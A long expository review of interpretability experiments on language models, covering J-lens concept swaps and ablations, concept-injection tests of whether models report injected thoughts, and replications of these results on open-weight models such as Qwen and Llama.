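The inference questions rule out the idea that the direction only makes the word "French" more likely. Some of them also take more than one step. To get from Spanish to the peseta, the model has to go from the language to a country and then to that country's former currency. The unchanged continuation is evidence that the swap did not simply promote French vocabulary. That could explain "Bonjour", but it should also have pushed the continuation towards French.

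Gurnee and colleagues call naming the language "explicit report" and the questions about authors, greetings and currencies "flexible inference". They call the other two tasks, continuing the passage and detecting the inserted sentence, "automatic". On their account, the model needs the J-space representation of Spanish for report and inference, but in automatic tasks it uses the same information without that representation.

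### What the swap could have missed

The tasks that the swap left unchanged may use a separate representation of the language, or they may read a shared one from tokens that the swap missed. The researchers made the swap in the question but not in the passage. When the model continues the passage, its attention heads can read directly from the passage's words, which may contain the same "Spanish" direction that the researchers changed in the question. Naming the language could depend on a summary at the question tokens, while writing in it could depend on the original text. Swapping the direction throughout the passage and the new text would help to distinguish these explanations.

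The detection task has another problem: its correct answer doesn't depend on which language is which. Suppose the activation at the question contains 3 units of Spanish, for the main text, and 1 unit of French, for the inserted sentence. The swap changes this to 1 unit of Spanish and 3 of French. Both languages are still present, so a model that relied entirely on these amounts could still answer "Yes". A passage entirely in Spanish would be a better test. If the model compares the language it has registered with the words in the passage, a swap to French should make it report a language switch that isn't there.

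In *JLence*, the Spanish-to-French J-lens swap made Gemma-2-9b continue the passage in fluent French. Such a swap can therefore change the language a model writes in, although it did not do so in Claude. The two experiments used different models, and the details of their methods also differed.

### A count that appears on request

A second experiment uses the length of a line of text. When a passage has line breaks at a roughly fixed width, a model has to track the length of each line to continue it. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue such a passage, to state the line length in characters, or to give only the first letter of that number. This time they applied the swap at every token position and replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

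| Task | Positions where numbers appeared in the readout | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break at about the right place | Same line break |
| State the count | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the count's first letter | More than 20 | "F" | "S" |

The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial across eleven passages. Both answers about the count reliably changed to match the swap, but the line breaks did not.

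In the first-letter task, the model used the count without saying a number. Numbers still appeared at more positions than when it had to state the count, so they can't simply have been words it was about to output. But the letter is a coarse measure, because "F" fits every number from 40 to 59 and "S" every number from 60 to 79. An exact replacement would also have turned 46 into 66, but the stated count was slightly off. The activation may have contained several neighbouring numbers. In another test with a line of 40 characters, the readout included 39, 41 and 43 as well as "forty".

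The unchanged line break is weaker evidence for a separate representation than it may seem. No numbers appeared in the readout, so the swap may have had almost nothing to exchange, as with the number words in the 192 trials. The model still broke the lines in the right place, which is better evidence because it must have had some information about length in another form. That information could be a count of the characters so far or the room left on the line.

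Neither experiment shows that a task is unaffected when a concept is present and the swap reaches every position where the model could read it. In the language experiment, the concept was present in the J-lens readout, but the researchers edited only the question. In the line-length experiment, they edited every position, but the concept was absent from the readout when the model continued the text.

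Other experiments suggest that the name of a property and the property itself can have separate representations. In one, researchers gave the model the same passage after one of two questions. When the question asked for the next word, the model answered with an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When it asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. They found the same pattern with verb tense, British spelling, register, grammatical number and tone. In their invited commentary, Dehaene and colleagues interpret this kind of result as the same information moving from automatic to accessible processing when a task requires it.

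Gurnee and colleagues compared the two representations more directly by measuring both at once. They showed the model a snippet of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They then measured how active the J-lens vector for "Python" was and how strongly the model's activations matched a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed. They ran similar tests for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. The instruction typically raised the J-lens activation for the imagined property's name by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

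The name and the property can therefore vary independently. But the probe shows only that information about the property can be read outside J-space, not that the model uses it to continue a text.

### Removing the strongest J-lens directions

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a broader experiment that did not require choosing a concept in advance. They found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position in each layer of a chosen band, and removed the activation's projection onto each vector. They did not remove vectors for tokens among the ten most likely outputs of an unedited run, because doing so could simply stop the model from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers.

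Two-step questions served as a positive control. The unedited model answered nearly all of them correctly, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. On ordinary text, the ablation affected most next-word predictions much less. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had inferred from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was more generic. For comparison, the researchers also removed random directions over the medium range of layers.

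They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared it with unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding answers in a text (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) |
| Score well below unedited Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
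| Smaller loss when the model writes out its steps | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), tested with and without written steps |

This experiment covers some of what the swaps missed because it removes active directions at every position. Most predictions on ordinary text survived, which suggests that continuing a text often doesn't need those directions. The result is weaker evidence about a particular concept such as Spanish, which may not have been among the ten strongest directions or may still have been represented by related ones.

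The ablation left the directions for the model's likely outputs in place, which may have preserved performance on some tasks. In a sentiment test, the model's internal judgement and its answer can be the same word, so if "negative" is a likely output, the ablation doesn't remove it. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the internal judgement is "spider" and the answer is "8", so the ablation can remove "spider". Excluding likely outputs makes sense in an experiment on unspoken steps, but it means that a task the model can still do after the ablation may depend on J-space for its answer.

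The tasks also differ in what the model has to write. All five that survived the ablation can be done by choosing from a few options or picking something out of the prompt, while several that failed require longer text, where small errors can accumulate. The mathematics result suggests that length is not the whole explanation, because the model was more robust when it wrote out the steps, even though this gave the ablation more tokens to disturb. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to keep in J-space.

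A random control is useful only if it disturbs the model about as much as the ablation does. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average only 0.2% of an activation's squared length. The ten strongest J-lens directions probably contain much more, so the random edit would probably do less damage unless the researchers matched the two edits in size.

They did match the size of the edits in a related experiment, in which the model described its own stream of consciousness. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions made its language much more mechanical, while other edits of the same size left it close to normal. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain that result, but the experiment measured style rather than reasoning.

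### What makes a task automatic

The researchers describe automatic tasks as similar to those that people perform without deliberate focus. They also acknowledge that the category may not match intuition, and suggest that independence from J-space could serve as "an operational definition of automaticity" in language models. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks work without J-space is true by definition rather than a discovery.

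They do offer a criterion for when a model should need J-space, and its condition doesn't mention J-space. The condition is that the model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt calls for. This fits the question about greetings, where a different prompt could have required the model to pass "Spanish" to an operation that finds an author or a currency. It fits detecting an inserted sentence less well. That prompt asks the model to compare languages and report the result, so the criterion might have predicted that this task would need J-space too.

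The fourteen tasks are also hard to sort into automatic and flexible beforehand. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but only performance on MMLU held up after the ablation. The model may need J-space more when it has to produce an answer than when it can recognise one, but that is a different distinction. Performance also held up on finding the odd one out but not on completing analogies, although both require comparing concepts.

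Even when the task is to name a concept, the depth at which the model needs that concept's J-lens vector can vary. In a separate test, the model read descriptions such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one. For 63 such items, the researchers removed the implied concept's J-lens vector from either the early or the late workspace layers.

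Removing the vector in early layers left naming almost unchanged but made the model about five times as likely to give an answer it had been told to avoid. An edit of the same size to another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Removing the vector in late layers made the model less likely to say the concept, whether it had been told to name it or avoid it. Classifying tasks only by whether they need J-space would hide this difference between layers.

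Gurnee and colleagues chose the tasks for their targeted experiments because the flexible–automatic distinction seemed clear in those tasks. They acknowledge that for other computations "we have no way of predicting in advance" whether J-space will be involved, and say that a fuller account would have to supply such a prediction or replace the distinction with something more precise. Naming Spanish and writing in Spanish still responded differently to the swap, but the lack of a prediction limits how far that finding can be extended to other tasks.

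Interference between tasks could provide an independent definition of "automatic". Dehaene and colleagues noted that people have trouble when two tasks compete for the workspace, and suggested looking for the same effect in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then asked the model to solve a small arithmetic problem silently while copying a sentence. The answer ranked among the top five J-lens readings at some point in 95% of trials, but in only 72% when the model also had to keep a concept in mind. The same approach could classify tasks as automatic or not by performance alone. If breaking lines is automatic, silent arithmetic should barely affect where the breaks fall, but it should make the model worse at stating how long the lines are.

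## Injected concepts that models can and cannot report

In the swap experiments, researchers exchanged one concept for another and asked the model an ordinary question. They can also add a concept unrelated to the conversation and ask the model whether it notices anything. Because they know which concept they added, they can check whether the model's report is correct. Several of these experiments show that a model can represent or use a concept that it fails to report.

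### Asking a model about an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a form of steering called concept injection on nine Claude models. For example, Lindsey made a vector for "dust" with the same kind of "Tell me about" prompt that Gurnee and colleagues later used for their concept vectors, then added a multiple of it to the residual stream at one layer.

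The test is a short conversation. A researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. The model's reply is fixed as "Ok." The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

Injecting a concept such as "dust" often makes a model mention it whether or not the model notices the injection, so the mention alone is weak evidence that it noticed. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it noticed an injected thought, and correctly identified the concept. The model also had to report noticing the thought before or at the same time as it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

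Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, meeting this strict criterion in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the model at a suitable strength. That figure is rough and probably slightly too high, because it comes from the best combination of layer and strength, with 50 trials for each combination. Without an injection, the production Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials. Models that had only been pretrained never scored above their own false-positive rate.

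An injected concept can affect the model's wording even when the model denies noticing it. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, the model denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheaters, and only then said it had found the injected thought. Both answers count as failures under the strict criterion.

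An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Small open models can fail this check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between their claims of detection and their "yes" answers to questions whose answer is plainly "no", so those claims are not evidence that the models noticed anything.

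### A correct report by another path

A model can describe its internal state correctly without the state having caused the description. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing. The researcher's intervention changes the state and separately causes the correct report. For example, a vector for "bread" may make the model say that it is thinking about bread only because the vector makes it talk about bread. Changes to the prompt can cause the same problem. A hint may influence the model's reasoning and separately lead the model to mention the hint.

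In Lindsey's protocol, a model's answer to whether a concept was injected is better evidence that it detected the injection than its naming of the concept. A bread vector could easily make the model output the word "bread", but it has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected, so it is hard to see why it would produce a "yes" unless the model had detected the disturbance. Morris and Plunkett therefore consider naming the concept much less informative. Lindsey also finds the detection more interesting, since a steered model would be expected to mention the concept after answering "yes".

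In a comment on Morris and Plunkett's post, Derek Shiller argued that even the "yes" could be a bypass. A playwright who stands to win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play about a neuroscientist might have the neuroscientist stimulate a patient's brain and ask whether they feel anything. The playwright would have the patient say yes so that the patient could go on to describe an aardvark. Similarly, an injected concept might make a model say "yes" because that answer leads naturally to a mention of the concept. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post acknowledging this possibility.

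To test Shiller's explanation, Lindsey changed the question so that a model that detected nothing should talk about a concept of its choice. The model could then mention the injected concept whichever answer it gave, but Opus 4.1 still reported detection in 18% of 50 trials. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because "yes" may still be the easier way to introduce the concept. The discussion under the post includes a proposal for a harder test, in which the researcher tells the model that some trials contain thoughts about one concept and then injects a different one. A model that answers "yes" only as a way to mention the injected concept should then tend to answer "no".

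### Two results from the same Llama model

In 2026 an independent researcher tried to repeat Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, a very large open model from Meta. The experiment used two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", and mainly injected them at layer 84 of 126, the same relative depth that worked best in Claude. None of the 400 injection trials met the strict criterion, and none of the 80 control trials produced a false positive. Trying three other layers and a finer range of strengths did not help. The concept did not appear in the coherent text the model wrote under weak injections, and when strong injections made the model name the concept, it wrote nonsense, such as long runs of the word "caps".

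The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training, rather than being a general property of large post-trained models. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran a much larger experiment on the same Llama model and did find detection:

| | Attempt with no successes | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
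| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
| Injection layers | 84, then also 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Injection strengths | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18, then finer steps | 7 to 10 in the main analysis |
| False positives | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |
| Claimed detection | Not enough for success | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer |
| Named the right concept | 0 of 400 under the strict criterion | 0.7–12.9%, depending on the layer |

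The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, detection and correct naming were both most common at layer 30. Detection was least common at layer 70, and correct naming at layer 80, where the rate was 0.7%. The other experiment tested no layer earlier than 70. At a rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would yield about three correct names. Even that is an overestimate, because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their percentages and accepted loosely related words as correct.

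The injection strengths may also have been unsuitable. Lederman and Mahowald found that almost all of Llama's answers became incoherent at strength 11. If the two scales are comparable, three of the five main strengths in the other experiment were too high for Llama to produce much coherent text. That experiment also used a lower-precision copy of the model, which could have affected the result. Its result of zero shows that Llama did not meet Claude's standard at the depth that suited Claude, but it is weak evidence about the earlier layers.

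The layer can matter a great deal in other models too. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked it to identify the sentence. The finished base version of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance was at layer 0 but only 37.7% of the time at layer 6. The disturbance was equally strong at each layer relative to the model's normal activity there.

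### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

Even at its best layer, Llama claimed to detect a thought far more often than it named the right one. The gap was larger for Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, where detection peaked at 53.9% and correct naming at 13.9%, each at its own best layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The models then guess, and correct guesses occur because the injection has pushed the model's words towards the concept.

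The wrong guesses support this account. About 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21% of its total. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have tended to resemble it instead.

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming more than detection. When they replaced the model's "Ok." with the concept, such as "Bread.", correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, while detection rose by at most 11.4. In another experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when they had injected it at layer 50 or later. Correct names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones, possibly because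 the injection takes time to override a default guess.

These results also count against Shiller's explanation, at least in the open models. If a model produced "yes" because that answer leads into mentioning the injected concept, it should usually have gone on to name the concept.

Claude may have default guesses too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Sonnet 4.5 had to continue from a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely word was "elephant". The J-lens already showed "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the question. The model may therefore take its guess from whatever concept is active in J-space at that point.

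Not every detection in the open models is genuine. At many layers, an injection made the model say that a *different* model had received a thought about as often as it said this of itself. Even at a layer where Qwen was much more likely to report a thought in itself than in another model, the injection led it to say that it could feel hands in 29% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald had once taken the difference between answers about the model itself and answers about another model as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. They became less confident after finding that longer questions about the model itself also reduced detection. They still think some detection is real, because at the better layers the model detected injections more often than it answered "yes" to any of their absurd questions.

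Other models show a similar gap between detecting and naming. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts, 9% of random vectors and nothing when there was no injection. It named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than when it received the same kind of injection without being asked about its thoughts. Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late ones, which suggests that the two rely on mostly separate mechanisms.

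A model's answers can carry information about an injected concept after the injection has stopped. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it. The text was the same with and without the injection, but under some prompts the model's answers and internal activity carried information about which concept had been injected. The paper does not establish whether one mechanism both detects the injection and identifies the concept. An anomaly detector combined with a leftover trace of the concept could produce the same result.

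### A concept that Llama uses but does not name

In Claude, the small J-space part of a concept vector accounts for nearly all of its influence on reports. Viswanath looked for the same division in Llama 3.3 70B by injecting the two parts of a concept separately, using Lindsey's question. The split was different from the one that Gurnee and colleagues used. They approximated each vector with 16 J-lens directions, whereas Viswanath projected it onto the $r$ strongest directions of the average Jacobian:

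$$v = P_r v + (I - P_r)v$$

Here $P_r$ is the projection, $P_r v$ is the J-space part and the other term is the remainder. Viswanath scaled each part to the length of the original vector before injecting it.

A separate decoder read the same activity. This was a natural language autoencoder, a tool from Anthropic that turns a model's activations into a description in ordinary English. In tests without the split, it named all 24 concepts that Viswanath injected. The main experiment, with $r = 2{,}000$, gave a clear contrast:

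| Part of the concept injected | Named by Llama | Named by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 80% | 100% |
| Remainder | 0% | 100% |

Viswanath also combined the J-space part of one concept with the remainder of another, such as "justice" and "loneliness". Llama named a concept in only three of the twelve trials, and each time it was the one from the J-space part. The decoder named both concepts every time. With only three answers, Llama's pattern could be due to chance, since a model equally likely to name either concept would name the J-space one all three times with a probability of one in eight.

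The remainder also made the injected concept's word between about a million and a billion times more likely in neutral text, on average. A word can become that much more likely and still not appear in the answer if its initial probability is tiny. This effect does not show that the model reasons with the remainder, because a direction that only makes a word more likely would have the same effect.

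The effect also casts doubt on whether the split isolated everything the J-lens is meant to detect. A J-lens vector is a direction that tends to make its word more likely, and the remainder also made the concept's word more likely. The projection may have left some of the concept's J-lens direction in the remainder, or later layers may have detected the concept there and written it back into J-space.

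The choice of 2,000 directions is another weakness. With 200 directions and 16 concepts, the result was reversed, and Llama named the concept about half the time from the remainder but never from the J-space part. Viswanath then tried other values and chose 2,000 because it gave the cleanest division. If the result held for new concepts with the number of directions fixed in advance, it would be much stronger evidence that J-space marks what Llama can report.

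The decoder's success is less surprising, because its input was the activity to which Viswanath had just added the concept. Its output also included made-up details, such as a reference to the Batman franchise, although it named no concepts in the control trials. The output shows that the remainder still contained enough information to identify the concept, but not that Llama's later layers used that information.

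### Why a missing report is weak evidence

A report can fail at several points after the model has formed the relevant representation. When Llama and Qwen answered that they did not detect a thought, Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens to compare "yes" with "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, the injection had often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than in trials without an injection. The late layers then suppressed this difference. Injections favoured "no" on questions unrelated to injected thoughts, so the signal was not a general tendency towards "yes".

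Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found an even wider gap between what a probe could detect and what models reported. Eight open models had to say whether someone had altered their computation, and their answers distinguished real interventions from sham ones no better than chance. Yet in the two models for which Ferrara calibrated the intervention's strength, a linear probe on the same activity detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model trained to report such interventions did so almost perfectly, which shows that the test could detect accurate reports.

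One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence after an intervention. Some information about the intervention therefore reached its output, but it did not change the yes-or-no answer that Ferrara had asked for.

Training can narrow the gap between what a probe can detect and what a model can report. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe could identify the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. By the end of training, the model was right almost 90% of the time. But Rubin and colleagues also found that a probe could locate the disturbance with above-chance accuracy in networks with random weights, so the probe's success is not evidence that the model used the information.

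Another of Lindsey's experiments gives better evidence that the model uses an injected concept. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into the model's activity before the forced answer, it more often said the word was intentional. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did not have the same effect.

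Here the injected concept changes a judgement about a past answer, without the model having to report an injected thought. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model, whereas reports of injected thoughts peaked about two thirds of the way through. The layer best for reports did not work for this judgement. A researcher who relied only on reports could therefore miss a layer where the same concept affects another task.

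## Repeating the swaps in open-weight models

Most of the lens swaps described so far were done on Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. Outsiders can repeat them only on open-weight models, which anyone can download and edit. Anthropic sent Nanda a draft of its study before publication. He repeated much of it on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, and *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports their findings.

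### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

The three researchers built their J-lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, while Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts. They computed Jacobians to the second-to-last layer and skipped the first four tokens of each prompt, whose vectors are unusually long. The small sample probably did little harm, since even ten prompts give a usable J-lens.

Qwen is weaker than Claude, so the researchers had to write new questions that it could answer. In each one they read or swapped the J-lens direction for an unspoken concept, and then did the same with three baselines. The first used the token for the answer, to test whether the concept's direction does anything that a direct push towards the answer would not. The second used the Chinese token for the concept, because Nanda suspects that Chinese models think in a mixture of Chinese and English. The third used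 the logit-lens direction for the English word.

For readings, they took the harmonic mean of the concept's ranks $r_i$ over $n$ questions:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/r_i}$$

A few excellent readings can strongly improve this measure. If a concept ranks first in one question and hundredth in another, the harmonic mean is about 2, while the ordinary average is 50.5. The swap test measured the change in the probability of the new correct answer. This is more lenient than the test on Claude, which required the new answer to rank first.

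Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-Lens*, a follow-up study, give examples of most of these kinds of question:

| Test | Example | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | "small", when the model completes "the opposite of 'big' is" in Spanish | Held, for readings and swaps |
| Typo | "restaurant", behind the misspelling "resturant" | Held |
| Association | "fame", in a passage about strangers whispering and holding up phones | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
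| Direct report | The model names an item from a category | Weak but positive effect of swaps |
| Two-step facts | "Mars", in a question about the colour of the fourth planet | Weak effect of swaps, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry | "dog", as a rhyme for "fog" | Failed |
| Arithmetic | An intermediate result | Failed |

Nanda accepts the low association scores because each passage had only one accepted concept, and related words often ranked much higher than unrelated ones.

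The tests that held up give the weakest evidence that a model computes with a concept. In the Spanish example, the English word "small" is a translation of the answer, so a swap may change the model's output without changing any reasoning. Nanda also warns that English and foreign words for the same thing probably have similar directions, which could make multilingual results look better than they are. The poetry and arithmetic tests gave some of the best evidence in Claude, but neither worked in Qwen. Nanda thinks Qwen's weaker abilities or mistakes by the experimenters could explain both failures. The lens may also have contributed to the arithmetic failure, because many models split numbers into single digits and so have no J-lens direction for a number such as 42.

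J-lens directions can change an open model's answers, even though swapping them had only a weak effect on reports. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model and rotated it to fit Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images. When they added it to the model's activity on a photo of a dog, the answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". However, researchers can choose how much of a direction to add, while a swap only exchanges what the activation already contains.

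### When swapping the answer works better

In two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect, and the answer baseline, which swaps the answer directly, worked better in every case. For example, in a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, exchanging "France" for another country made that country's capital somewhat more likely, but exchanging "Paris" for the new capital had a larger effect.

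In Sonnet 4.5, bridge swaps took effect at earlier layers than answer swaps. If Qwen has no such gap, its bridge swaps may succeed only because the vector for a country already contains some information about its capital.

Nanda attributes the result to the facts being too easy. The researchers could use only questions that Qwen answers without writing out its steps, and these included pairs like France and Paris. If the model relates such pairs linearly, as in the "Frenchness" account, it doesn't need to look up a second fact. This is a reasonable guess, but Nanda made it after seeing the result, and confirming it would require a test with harder facts.

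In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found some support in the small model Gemma-3-4B-it. They asked it for the capital of the state containing an American city, such as Dallas, and for the capital of the country containing a city outside the United States. At the last token of the prompt, the J-lens showed the state at an earlier layer than the state capital in 92% of the American questions. In 77% of the non-American questions, the national capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier, as it would if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital.

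Yet swaps worked on both kinds of question. When the researchers changed the state or country only at the city's token, at four times the normal strength, the new capital became the answer in 92% of the American pairs and 98% of the others. A high success rate therefore can't show whether a model takes two steps or one.

Wang and Reid (2026) got more encouraging results in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They repeated the experiments on two looped models, which run the same layers several times, with Qwen 3.6 27B as a baseline, and built each lens from 1,000 prompts. In the looped models, edits along J-lens directions changed what the models said and how they answered in the predicted ways, so the effects are not unique to Claude. But the same caution applies, because an edit that pushes the answer directly could also look like a success here.

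### Why Nanda is still persuaded

Nanda's main claim is that models have a working memory in which they store intermediate results for other computations to use. He treats the J-lens as a rough way of reading and editing that memory. Swaps may therefore fail because the lens is poor rather than because the model lacks such a memory, and Nanda expects the lens's errors to affect swaps more than readings. Removing a J-lens direction removes only part of the concept, and making the edit stronger to compensate also increases the effect of any error in the direction.

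He also relies mostly on the results from Claude, including the earlier onset of bridge swaps there. He sees no good alternative explanation for the results of several other experiments, such as the choice between repeating and switching.

There was also new evidence from Qwen, whose vocabulary contains Chinese tokens for whole phrases. When Qwen read ambiguous sentences, the J-lens showed several tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean?" Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun. When the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. The researchers picked prompts in which the tokens were prominent, steering at a single position did nothing, and removing the directions instead of steering against them had little effect.

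Nanda says he needed little convincing that such a memory exists because he already suspected it. He is less sure of the detailed claims about its properties, some of which may not hold in other models. This reservation is important to the question of whether tasks share a concept, because a model can store intermediate results without several tasks reading the same direction.

### From flags to currencies

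*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* tests more directly whether representations are shared, using models that answer questions about images. Such a model has an encoder that processes patches of the image, a connector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use, and the language model itself. The study fits one lens to the encoder and another to the language model. Both measure how a small change affects the final vectors at text positions, so a researcher can read an image patch as a list of words. In a kitchen picture, patches on the fruit produced "banana" and "apple".

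A photograph of a bicycle doesn't contain the token "bicycle" as a text prompt would, so the researchers expected the concept to be spread over more directions. They therefore described each concept with a set of directions, chosen in two ways. Word-form sets contain the name and its variants, such as "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese name. To build greedy sets, the researchers subtracted the model's average activity for other flags from its activity for one flag, found the token whose direction best matched the difference, removed the part that direction explained, and repeated the search on what was left. The greedy set for the Canadian flag included "maple", even though it ranked only 116th in the readout.

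An exchange between two words does not extend easily to sets, so the researchers used a different edit. They ran the same question with two flags and combined the activity:

$$h' = (I - P)\,h^s + P\,h^t$$

Here $h^s$ is the activity from the run on the original flag, and $h^t$ is the activity from the run on the replacement. $P$ projects onto the space spanned by both countries' directions. The edited activity takes its component in that space from the replacement run and everything else from the original run.

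On Qwen3-VL-8B, the size and choice of the set hardly affected the model's ability to name the new country. They made a large difference to its capital:

| Directions for each country | Answers changed: "Which country?" | Answers changed: "What is its capital?" |
|---|---|---|
| The country's name alone | Nearly all | Fewer than half |
| All word forms, about eight | Nearly all | Fewer than half, but more than with the name alone |
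| Greedy set of five | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Five well-chosen directions did better than eight variants of the name, so the number of directions does not explain the improvement.

The researchers then kept the flag and the directions fixed and varied the question. When they changed Ireland to Tunisia using 25 directions for each country, four of the six answers that depended on the country changed to Tunisia's, including the capital (from "Dublin" to "Tunis") and the currency code (from "EUR" to "TND"). The internet domain and the telephone calling code did not. Over 51 pairs of countries, the larger greedy sets changed most answers to most questions, and calling codes were the least reliable. Broader sets also raised the average success rate in all nine models tested, from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families.

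A shared representation would produce these results, but the edit can transfer more information than a lens swap does. The replacement activity comes from a run in which the model was given the Tunisian flag *and the same question*, so in later layers it may already contain "Tunis". The researchers kept answer words out of the greedy sets, but other words in a set could still overlap with the answer.

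Another of their tests, which edited windows of three, five or nine consecutive layers, makes this less worrying. Near the end of the model, a narrow window was enough to change the country's name, but the capital changed much more often with a wide window that began earlier. If the edit simply inserted a finished answer, a narrow late window should have worked for the capital too. The model apparently needed the new country early enough to use it in working out the capital.

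Questions with a further step were harder. When the researchers changed Denmark to Jamaica and asked for the code of an airport serving the capital, the answer changed from "CPH" (Copenhagen) to "SIN" (Singapore) instead of the correct "KIN" (Kingston). Across 40 questions of this kind, editing the directions for both the country and its capital worked better than editing only those for the country.

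### Enough for an answer, but rarely needed

A successful edit shows that a model can use a set of directions, but the model may not depend on them. To test whether it does, the researchers ran each capital question once with the flag and once with a plain grey image. They kept the cases that the model got right only with the flag.

To test sufficiency, they took the component along the country's directions from the flag run and inserted it into the grey run. If the model then named the right capital, the component was sufficient. To test necessity, they replaced the same component in the flag run with the one from the grey run. If the answer became wrong, the component was necessary.

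With 35 directions per country, the component restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases, but it was both sufficient and necessary in only 15%. So in roughly four out of five cases where the component could restore the answer, the model also answered correctly without it.

The rest of the model's activity must have contained enough information to identify the capital. It may have included another representation of the country, or the model may have been able to get from the flag to the capital without using any representation of the country. By contrast, when the capital's own directions were necessary for the original answer, they were usually also sufficient to restore it.

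In the Ireland experiment, then, swapping one set of country directions can change the model's answers about both the capital and the currency, but the model may normally use other information for each answer as well.

Necessity also fell with model size in all three families. Larger models may store facts more redundantly. Another possible explanation is that the researchers used 25 directions per country in every model. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so the same number of directions may have captured a smaller share of the concept. Neither explanation alone accounts for the changes in sufficiency, which rose with size in Gemma and DeepSeek but fell in Qwen.

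### Concepts longer than one token

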